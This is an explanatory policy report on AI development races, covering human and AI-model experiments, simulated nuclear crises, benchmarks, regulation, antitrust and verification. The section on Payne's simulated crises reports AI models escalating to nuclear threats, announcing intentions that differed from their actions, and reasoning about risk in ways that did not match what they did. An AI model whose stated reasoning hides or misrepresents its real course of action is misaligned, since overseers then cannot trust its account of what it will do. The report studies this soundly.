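Experiments can give better evidence than a single crisis because the researchers set the payoffs and many people face the same choice. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as rival technology companies. Their main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs.

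In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. A player earned 1 point if both chose Safe, 2 if both chose Unsafe, 2.4 for choosing Unsafe alone and 0.6 for choosing Safe alone. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. The company ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

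The winner, but not the loser, then risked a setback that would wipe out all its earnings from the race. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. One who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced half that risk.

The table shows what a player would expect to earn if both players stuck to one choice throughout. The last column shows how often people chose Unsafe after the first round.

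| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe alone | Both unsafe | Safe alone | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 | 56% |

At 10%, the race is a deadlock. At 60% and 90%, it is a stag hunt. Someone choosing between these two plans should play Safe at 60% only if they are at least 68% sure that the rival will too, whereas at 90% they need to be only 3% sure.

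Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but they found practically no difference. They also predicted that people's attitudes to risk would affect how often they chose Unsafe. Before the race, each participant picked one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70, but these choices did not predict behaviour in the race.

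The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how people behaved at the higher risks. People in that group did choose Unsafe more often. The difference is statistically significant in tests that treat every participant as independent, but not in regressions that account for paired players influencing each other.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns, which are weaker evidence because the two had not predicted them. The clearest was that people tended to copy their rival's last choice. In one regression, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. The type of regression they had planned in advance gives a smaller effect, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

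The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this effect was significant in only one of the two most detailed regressions. When a player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates suggest the opposite pattern, with leaders more likely to choose Unsafe again. Even a clear effect of falling behind wouldn't show irrationality, because a rational player who is losing also has reason to gamble, as the laggard does in Roussel and colleagues' model.

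### Why copying a rival can be strategic

Copying can be a good strategy, even if it looks like a reflex. Suppose the maximum risk is 90% and the rival always chooses Unsafe. A player who starts with Safe and then copies the rival finishes half a step behind, so the rival wins the prize and faces the risk of losing everything. The copier averages 16.6 points and the rival 11.8. If the copier had chosen Unsafe from the start, the two would have tied and averaged 6.8 each. If both players start with Safe and then copy each other, neither ever chooses Unsafe, and each gets 59.

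Always choosing Safe is more vulnerable, because a rival can choose Unsafe once, play Safe for the rest of the race and win by half a step. Over nine rounds, the rival runs a risk of only 10%, even when the maximum risk is 90%.

Fernández Domingos and Han compared four strategies: always choosing Safe, always choosing Unsafe, starting Safe and then copying the rival, and starting Unsafe and then copying the rival. At 90% risk, the only equilibrium is for both players to start Safe and copy. At 10% and 60%, the equilibria are always choosing Unsafe and starting Unsafe then copying. When such players meet, they always choose Unsafe. People who calculated perfectly and considered only these strategies would therefore always choose Unsafe at 60% and never at 90%. Real participants followed their rivals, as a calculating player might, but chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both risk levels.

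Executives might do better than the participants, who could earn a bonus of at most £5 in a session of about 20 minutes. Executives have advisers, more time and more reason to get the answer right. They may also do worse, since their careers and their investors' money depend on winning, which gives them a motive for error that the participants lacked. The experiment can't show how often a chief executive would choose the unsafe option. But participants who saw their own risk on the screen in every round barely reacted to it, so it is unwise to assume that publishing a higher estimate of the risk will slow a race by itself.

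The game also leaves out the main danger in an AI race, which is harm to everyone, because a setback in the game hurts only the winner. People might be more careful if their choices could cause such harm, or less careful if they expected others to bear most of it. The players also couldn't talk, make agreements or punish anyone after the race.

### The same race played by AI models

A month later, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reported a version of the race played by AI language models. In the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 22%, and Claude Opus 5 33%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano chose it 54% of the time, close to the human participants' 56%. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranged from 73% to 83%. All three companies have since released newer models.

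Models can match people's average behavior and still play differently. Pham and colleagues sorted the races by their sequence of moves and found eleven common patterns. People produced all eleven, while every Claude Opus 5 race the researchers examined fell into two. The best predictor of a player's moves also varied. It was the rival's last move for people and Claude Sonnet 5, the gap between the companies for GPT-5-nano, and the level of risk, which people had largely ignored, for two of the Gemini models. A simulation that uses copies of one model to represent a population of executives would therefore miss much of the variety among real people.

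A model can also make sensible-looking moves without following the game. Pham and colleagues tested this most thoroughly on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small, older model from Alibaba. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and an expected payoff only 17% of the time. When the researchers replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q, its behaviour depended on which letter stood for which choice. Larger models may well do much better, but an AI adviser that can explain the rules of a crisis may still misjudge its current state.

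The prompt's description of the executive also affected GPT-5-nano's choices, even though the rules and payoffs were the same. When it was in the lead in races with three to five companies, it chose Unsafe 6% of the time if the prompt described a very cautious executive and 63% of the time if the prompt described a very risk-tolerant one.

### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put AI models in charge of two fictional nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which now have successors, played 21 games. Each pair played six times, and each model played itself once.

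On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Sometimes the simulation made a nuclear action more extreme than the model had chosen, and only the side that took the action knew it was an accident.

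In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times the accident rule turned a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. No model ever chose any of the eight options that were concessions, whereas both leaders made concessions in 1962.

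The rules of the simulation explain part of this. The side that escalated further on a turn generally gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. A model that made concessions would usually have lost territory and got nothing in return, since the rules awarded no points for peace. Some prompts also described the model's opportunity as one that might not come again. The models may therefore have escalated so much because they understood fairly accurately what the games rewarded. Their escalation doesn't show that they would recommend nuclear strikes to a government that told them it mainly wanted to avoid a war.

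GPT-5.2's response to deadlines is harder to dismiss. Without a deadline, it typically went no further than nuclear posturing and lost all four of its games against other models. With one, it typically went as far as threatening all-out nuclear attack and won six games out of eight. This could be rational, because restraint on the last turn earns no future reward and a side that is about to lose has little left to protect. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne can't be sure the deadlines caused the change. But anyone who tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have thought it much more restrained than it was in games with deadlines.

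GPT-5.2's opponents made that mistake. Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's habit of bluffing might hide a real strike, predicted that it would hold back anyway, and lost on that turn. Many of the critics' historical cases look similar, with a leader who had an accurate warning but still misjudged what it meant.

Payne could read the models' reasoning in full, which nobody could do with Kennedy's, but the models' reasoning is still an uncertain guide to their behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4 once wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and on the same turn escalated to a strategic nuclear threat. Achen and Snidal's advice to judge by behaviour seems sound for AI models too.

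### When the cooperative choice is the irrational one

*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 short scenarios about risks such as military escalation and election manipulation. Each scenario has the structure of a simple game, such as a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. In 39% of cases on average, the models failed to choose the action that was best for both sides together.

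That figure is not a rate of irrationality. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player who cares only about its own payoff should never choose the action that is best for both players. The table shows how often five of the models chose it.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 26% |
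| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% |

Grok 4.1 Fast behaved almost exactly as the theory predicts in the prisoner's dilemmas. Claude 4.5 Opus did the opposite, perhaps because it was trained to value the other side's welfare. In one scenario, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival faces the same choice. Claude 4.5 Opus chose to limit them and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate. If one rival followed Claude and the other followed Grok in prisoner's dilemmas like this one, the side following Claude would hold back alone about 96% of the time, which is the worst result for that side.

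The stag hunts measure something closer to trust, because either choice can be rational in them. Gemini 3 Flash usually raced in the prisoner's dilemmas and usually held back in the stag hunts, which suggests it distinguished between the two games. GPT-5.2 did nearly the reverse, which is hard to explain as selfish calculation.

Another AI model wrote the scenarios, and Cobben and colleagues presented each one only once, with no history between the players. The results show how models respond to a clearly described dilemma, whereas a real minister would first have to work out which game the country was in.

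### If leaders take advice from AI models

Payne notes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, but that defence ministries are already exploring how AI could support human judgement in a crisis. An AI adviser could help with what people in the race experiment did badly, by laying out the payoffs at a 60% and a 90% risk and showing that far less trust is needed at 90%. Leaders would be wise to ask for that calculation before a recommendation, and to have ordinary software check the arithmetic.

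Correct advice can still encourage a race if it answers too narrow a question. When Pham and colleagues gave Qwen a verified summary of what each choice would bring in the current round, it chose Unsafe 61% of the time, compared with 52% without the summary, and earned no more. The difference in choices could be due to chance. But the summary left out how the race would develop, and Unsafe always earns more in the current round.

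Leaders can also steer a model towards the advice they want without noticing. A minister who describes the country as a declining power with one last chance pushes the model towards escalation. Asking several models, and describing the situation to each from both sides, would expose some of this bias. If the recommendation changes when only the wording does, it isn't a sound basis for a decision.

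Whether restraint is rational could depend on which AI model a rival consults. In the earlier stag hunt with a 20% risk of disaster, a side needed to be at least 44% sure of its rival's restraint before holding back. Racing would be better against a rival that followed GPT-5.2 as it behaved in the stag hunts above, because that rival would hold back only 31% of the time, while restraint would be better against one that followed Claude 4.5 Opus, which would hold back 70% of the time. Knowing which model a rival consults would therefore be useful to a government, but the next software update could make that knowledge out of date.

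Using the same model on both sides wouldn't necessarily prevent escalation. In Payne's simulation, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 reached nuclear use on the fourth turn. The GPT-5.2 game had no deadline, though, and GPT-5.2's behaviour changed more under a deadline than any other model's. Before relying on an AI adviser in a crisis, a government should test the exact version it will use in simulations where there is a deadline and its own side is losing.

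## Choosing rules that change the incentives of companies

A rule is most useful if it addresses the reason companies aren't slowing down. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company gains by racing whatever the others do, so fines and liability can help by making racing less profitable. In a stag hunt, each company would slow down if it trusted the others to do the same, and independent evaluators can check that they have. A compulsory wait is useful if people have too little time to study a new model before it helps build the next one. In a deadlock, companies prefer a race to a joint slowdown, so a government would have to impose any slowdown on behalf of everyone else.

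### Fines and liability

In the earlier game with a 5% risk of disaster, winning safely is worth 1. A company gains 0.50 by racing if its rival holds back, and 0.95 if its rival races. An expected fine above 0.50 turns this prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and one above 0.95 makes restraint the better choice whatever the rival does. If regulators catch only half of all violations, the fines have to be twice as large, above 1.0 and 1.9, so even the smaller one is more than the value of winning.

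The fines proposed in Congress are far smaller. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. For a company just over that threshold, which takes in about $1.4 million a day, one violation could cost most of each day's revenue, but it would cost a company with annual revenue of $50 billion less than 1%.

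Liability lets people who suffer harm sue the company that caused it, so the company has to count losses that would otherwise fall on outsiders. In the earlier alarm example, the alarm had a 2% chance of being real, a disaster did 1,000 units of harm and halting did 10. A company that had to choose immediately between halting and carrying on would halt if it expected to pay for more than half of the harm from a disaster. But if paying 300 would bankrupt the company, it would lose an average of 6 by ignoring the alarm and 10 by halting, even if the law held it responsible for all the harm. Liability therefore works better against harms that a company can afford than against the worst disasters.

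In Tan's model, the prospect of a disaster doesn't discourage a company from going first, because the disaster would hurt the leader and the follower equally. Liability would still count against going first, because only the company responsible would pay damages. Amodei, quoted by thezvi, wants companies to remain liable even when they have complied with AI regulations, but doesn't think liability is enough by itself.

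### What models of sanctions and rewards find

Han, one of the two researchers behind the race experiment with human players, has also worked with other colleagues on mathematical models of regulating a race. In *To regulate or not* (2019), teams either follow safety precautions or ignore them, and gradually copy whichever strategy earns more. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) sets out the payoffs. In each round, two teams share an income in proportion to their speeds, and a careful team also pays for its precautions. The first team to finish wins a large prize, but an unsafe team may cause a disaster and lose all its gains.

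Suppose the prize for winning is worth far more than the income along the way, and unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast as careful ones. If nothing goes wrong, two unsafe teams earn 1.5 times as much per round as two careful ones, because they finish sooner. A 33% risk of disaster cancels this advantage, so above that risk two teams would do better if both were careful. But in a population split evenly between the two strategies, unsafe teams earn more until the risk reaches about 78%, because a careful team always loses the race to an unsafe one. Between 33% and 78%, outside pressure to be careful could make all the teams better off.

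Below 33%, the same pressure would do harm. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) reports that punishing unsafe development unconditionally can reduce welfare in short races by holding back beneficial innovation. Rewarding careful teams can avoid this problem, according to *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives*.

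Welfare in these models includes only the teams' own payoffs. If a disaster also did outsiders harm worth nine times the prize, careful development would be better for society at any risk above about 3%. Over-regulation is a serious concern for products whose failures mostly hurt their makers, but less so for AI that could cause a catastrophe.

Bad publicity can also act as a sanction. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that customers discover a team's unsafe practices and refuse its product. The team then loses its income for that round but can still win the final prize. Exposure might therefore restrain a company that depends on this year's sales but hardly affect one that expects to win the final prize.

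### Evaluators, disclosure and conditional pledges

A conditional pledge, such as Anthropic's promise to delay if its rivals are careful, gives those rivals a reason to be careful. Only the company that makes the pledge enforces it, and that company may not know whether the condition has been met. It could find out through disclosure rules and outside evaluators.

Disclosing unreleased models makes it harder for companies to race in secret. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a framework for legislation published in June, would also let the government block dangerous models. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework would require companies to publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days, with civil penalties for false statements. Six months may be too long, because pacing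 can collapse after a shorter period of secrecy.

Companies can also write reports that technically comply with a rule but reveal little. thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that would be hard to game, and notes that Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's AI law and another for its own use.

Outside evaluators who work within a company can check what the company leaves out. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms Anthropic announced in October. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly.

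These terms are fairly strong for a voluntary arrangement, but they still depend on the company. Anthropic chose METR as the evaluator, and METR can report a danger but can't stop it. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued that six people can't audit a frontier lab, and that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Anthropic's June framework proposes a partial remedy, a system that would rate evaluators and assign them to companies so that no company can pick a lenient one.

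In a stag hunt, six well-placed people might be enough, because they would only need to notice a forbidden training run, which takes much less work than verifying that the models are safe.

### Testing and the power to stop training

Mandatory testing gives the public and rival companies better evidence, but it slows a dangerous project only if a bad result has consequences. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a proposal for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Commerce Department, to evaluate models before release. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the tests weren't finished by a deadline.

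If a developer may release a model whenever the tester misses a deadline, an overworked tester benefits the developer as much as a favourable one. Suppose five companies each finish a model every two months, and the government has one testing team that needs 30 days per model. The team can test 12 of the 30 models each year, and the other 18 are released untested. Without a deadline, a slow agency would delay safe models too, so the practical solution is to pay for enough testers.

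Tests before release also come too late for dangers that arise inside the company, as they did at OpenAI in July and September. Amodei's November proposal therefore requires a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains that authorities could block training, internal use or release if a model posed an unacceptable risk, or if it reached a certain level of capability without matching safeguards.

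A power to block training addresses the commitment problem directly, because each company knows that its rivals can't carry on after it stops. Its value depends on how much proof officials need before they can use it. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Companies that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties.

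"Imminent" is a demanding standard for a danger that nobody can measure well. In the alarm example, halting was worthwhile at a 2% chance of disaster, which few officials would call imminent. Anthropic once could not show from its own tests whether the risk from its models was low or high. When the evidence is that poor, the side that has to prove its case will usually lose. A rule that made developers show that training was safe enough would stop more of the dangerous projects, but also more of the harmless ones.

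Officials may also decide not to use the power. A government that thinks it is in a race with another country has much the same incentives as the companies it supervises.

### A wait before a new model helps build the next

Amodei also proposes that a much more capable model should not help improve its successors for roughly 60 to 90 days, a period that regulators could extend. The wait would give people time to study each model before it speeds up research.

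If a new generation takes 180 days to build, a 90-day wait adds at most 50% to the interval between generations. If AI shortens the work to 30 days, the same wait could make the interval four times as long. The rule therefore slows runaway self-improvement much more than ordinary progress. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, it lowers the top speed, which can make pacing easier to sustain.

Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version. With generations 180 days apart, this adds at most 8% to the time between them, and the real delay should be smaller because people and older models continue the research. Two weeks is short for an outside investigation. METR's study of Anthropic took about eleven weeks, which would fit into 90 days but not 60. The difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 roughly indicates how much longer Anthropic would wait if its rivals had to wait too.

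A company could evade the rule by releasing many upgrades, each too small to count as a big improvement. It might also label capability research as safety work, since Anthropic's version allows a new model to help with safety and security once the company judges it safe for internal use. Someone with access to the company's systems would have to check what the model was doing.

### What the proposals of 2026 require

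Companies, their employees and politicians produced many plans for slower or safer AI development in the second half of 2026. By early December, none of the main plans legally required any company to slow down.

| Proposal | What it would do | What it binds companies to do now |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July 23 | Let the government suspend development | Nothing unless it becomes law |
| Employee letter, July 28 | Prepare tools for a possible slowdown | Nothing |
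| Amodei's first essay, September 12 | Coordinate pacing among companies and countries | Nothing |
| White House Accord, September 29 | Add internal controls and outside audits | Nothing in law, though six companies signed it |
| Anthropic's leaked bill, October 16 | Let the government ask a court to block a model | Nothing unless it becomes law |
| Amodei's second essay, November 30 | Require assessments, audits and waits | Nothing |

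In the employee letter "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,200 people at leading AI companies asked the US government only to help build the means to slow down if that ever became necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI supported the effort in a statement, quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which said the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". The letter is useful evidence about the incentives companies face because it acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

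In September, Amodei proposed three steps: evaluators inside companies, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then agreements with other governments. Sam Altman agreed on pacing and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", which Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* rightly distinguishes from support for a particular policy. Mark Zuckerberg was less enthusiastic because, as Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports, he thought companies already had strong reasons to fix their models, since customers won't buy dangerous products.

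The White House Accord covers controls but not the speed of AI development. Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, use an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

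The original text had no deadlines. On December 3 the White House announced some, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists:

- By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing controls.
- By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then.

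The dates make it easier to notice a broken promise. A company that publicly promised to hire an auditor and never did might also face a complaint that it had misled customers. But a company could meet every deadline without delaying any model.

Anthropic's leaked bill would have had legal force, but critics thought it too weak. The Next Web reported in October that evaluators would not need a licence and the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it. In its June framework, the company had accepted overriding state law only in exchange for federal rules at least as strict, and in November Amodei said states should be free to go further in most areas. The text Anthropic eventually gives Congress will be better evidence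 of its position than the leaked bill.

Even a popular bill would be hard to pass. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Rob Wiblin counts 56 Democratic senators and at least 250 Democratic representatives after the midterm elections. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so at least 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives would have to join them. Wiblin thinks narrower measures, such as protection for whistleblowers, could win that much support.

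Some companies slowed down in 2026, but probably mostly for reasons other than the proposals. OpenAI's pauses followed security incidents. Anthropic's six-week delay is the slowdown most likely to have been inspired by the pacing campaign, since Amodei announced it as a step towards his own principles. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, staff used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, and Anthropic had also held back the full internal use of one frontier model. There is no public sign that Google, Meta or xAI has delayed a model in response.

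### How companies have kept voluntary promises

Nearly all the rules in force are voluntary, so it matters whether companies keep their promises. The record is mixed. Anthropic withdrew its unconditional promise to pause before anything had tested it. About a month after OpenAI announced a 30-minute limit for stopping a suspicious run, its staff missed that limit.

The companies have done better at keeping their promise to admit evaluators. Anthropic made the promise on September 12 and had METR working inside the company within about five weeks. But CNA reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had first sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. thezvi concludes that the companies have not delivered the full employee-like access they promised. Protecting trade secrets was harder than the companies had expected.

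Companies keep a promise most easily when it describes what they already do. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* argues that every signatory of the White House Accord already had the controls the accord describes. If so, near-perfect compliance in January would be little evidence that the same companies would keep a promise that lost them customers. Promises to admit evaluators or publish reports are still worth having because they make later breaches more visible, but they are not enough to sustain a long slowdown.

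### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

Competition law allows a company to slow down on its own, but it may prohibit rivals from agreeing to slow down together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts treat some agreements between competitors, including bare agreements to restrict output, as illegal whatever their purpose. Courts judge other agreements by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

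Under antitrust law, a pact to slow AI progress could look like an agreement to restrict output. In a 1978 case, the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding was justified on safety grounds. But David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output in the end, and that the law protects restrictions that support a legitimate joint project, Clubic reports.

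The form of the agreement therefore matters. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told Clubic that the companies would have been safer if they had discussed developing safety procedures together, with slower releases as a result. Amodei's idea of capability checkpoints is closer to this. Under his approach, a model that could reliably break into computer systems, for example, would have to pass agreed safety tests before its developer trained it further.

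Common standards can also lower safety. European regulators fined carmakers about a billion dollars after the companies worked together on cleaner emissions technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required. AI companies that agreed on a minimum set of tests might likewise be tempted to agree not to do more.

The consumers who sued in September claim that Amodei's essay and his rivals' same-day replies amounted to an agreement to give customers less, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). If courts accepted that argument, companies in a stag hunt would have trouble telling each other that they were willing to hold back. Pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model needs no contract, but each firm has to expect the other to pace, and they can hardly form that expectation without communicating.

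A government could remove the risk in several ways:

- Congress could require every frontier company to slow down. A company that obeys a law isn't making a deal with its competitors, and the law would also solve the commitment problem.
- Congress could exempt safety agreements from competition law. The companies would then be free to agree but would still have to keep their word.
- The Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could say in advance that it would not object to a particular plan. This is quicker, but it would not stop customers from suing.

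Most of the competition experts polled for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption, and many wanted official guidance instead. One warned that industries have often used safety to justify standards that harmed competition. Amodei had asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations, while Altman said companies could start without one. Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October AI companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption, and that the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging".

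Guidance on a narrow plan seems the best short-term choice. It could let companies share test methods and evidence that they have paused, while each still sets its own timetable. Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks existing antitrust law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

### The charge of regulatory capture

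Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to serve itself. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of this in a September 13 post, reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). He wrote that the two companies hold a duopoly at the frontier and could slow down whenever they liked. In his view, they were using safety to obtain a cartel, an approval process that would replace product liability, and evaluators to police weaker competitors. He also disputed METR's independence, alleging ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

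Sacks's invitation to "go ahead" and slow down is fair if the danger is above Fudenberg and Koh's upper cutoff. Between their two cutoffs, slowing down alone isn't in a company's interest, so an honest company would ask for a rule that binds its rival, just as a scheming one would. Sacks also wrote that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was for the two companies "to agree not to build it". Competition law may forbid such an agreement, and in the same post he told them to stop asking for an exemption.

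His charge about liability doesn't fit Amodei's November proposal, which would leave liability in place. The worry about competitors is harder to dismiss. An audit that costs $20 million a year would take 4% of revenue at a company with annual revenue of $500 million, but 0.04% at one with $50 billion. AI Central adds that if Congress turns the White House Accord into law, the largest companies will have written rules that they already meet but that smaller rivals would have to pay to meet.

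Who bears the burden of each rule matters more than the companies' motives. A required wait before using a much stronger model mainly burdens the leading companies and gives followers time to catch up. Size thresholds, such as the one in the June draft, spare small companies the audits. An exemption from competition law mostly helps large companies, and federal rules that displace stricter state laws help every developer they cover. A legislator who suspects regulatory capture could therefore support the wait, the liability and the thresholds but oppose the exemption and the federal override of state laws.

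Other critics complain that the companies are asking for too little. Representative Greg Casar responded to Amodei's November essay by calling for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to impose one. A ban would make clear what the companies had to do, but it would still need inspectors and an agreed test for when an AI had become too powerful. It would also apply only to developers within reach of American law.

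## Choosing agreements and crisis channels between states

A law can make every company in a country slow down, but no court can hold the United States and China to a promise to each other. An agreement between them will last only if each can detect a breach in time to respond and does better by keeping the agreement than by breaking it. A crisis channel requires much less agreement about goals. Two governments that both want to race have no use for a treaty to slow down, but they may still want to avoid a war over an accident.

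### What an agreement has to make visible

Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months in data centres that use a great deal of electricity. An agreement could limit the chips, the data centres, the training runs or the research behind them.

Limits on training runs usually set a maximum number of calculations. Suppose a chip can do 10^15 calculations a second and training uses 40% of that capacity. The chip then does about 10^21 in a month, so a run of 10^26 takes about 100,000 chips for a month, or 10,000 for ten months. A government that knows where its rival's chips are can therefore tell which sites have enough chips for such a run, without reading any code.

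A fixed limit becomes too loose as researchers find better methods. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, 10,000 chips can do after two years what 90,000 could do at the start. An agreement would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research as well. Research is the hardest part to detect because a description of a better training method can fit on a few pages, although people generally need chips to test it.

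Some of the chips are also in other countries. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that on November 16 the US government tightened its export rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. An agreement that covered only sites in the United States and China would miss any computing power that either side rented elsewhere.

Export controls can make chips harder to count, too. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of the American chips it may still buy while it builds up its own industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). American sales records don't cover the chips China makes for itself.

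### Ways to check

States may be able to reach an agreement only if each can check what the other does, as *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) points out, and every method of checking misses something.

| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers, from factory and sales records and counts on site | Where chips are and who owns them | Smuggled chips, secret factories, what the chips are doing | Governments could start now, but would have to trace chips already sold |
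| Satellite images and electricity data | Large data centres, including undeclared ones | Small or well-hidden sites, what the chips are doing | In use |
| Inspectors on site | Forbidden work at declared sites | Undeclared sites | Feasible once governments allow access |
| Monitors on the traffic between chips | Many chips working together on one model | Training that looks like ordinary use | Needs development and testing |
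| Checks of training records | Whether a run matches what the developer declared | Runs on chips that nobody is tracking | Mostly at the research stage |
| Security features inside chips | A chip's rough location or type of work | Older chips, tampering | Early versions exist, but replacing older chips would take years |
| Whistleblowers and spies | Secret sites and research | Projects with a few loyal staff | In use |

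Monitoring traffic between chips works because training a large model requires thousands of them to exchange data constantly, whereas answering users' questions requires this only within small groups. A cap on traffic between groups could let a data centre serve customers but not train a new model. This distinction is becoming less reliable because in reinforcement learning a model produces huge numbers of answers and then learns from them, so much of the training resembles ordinary use.

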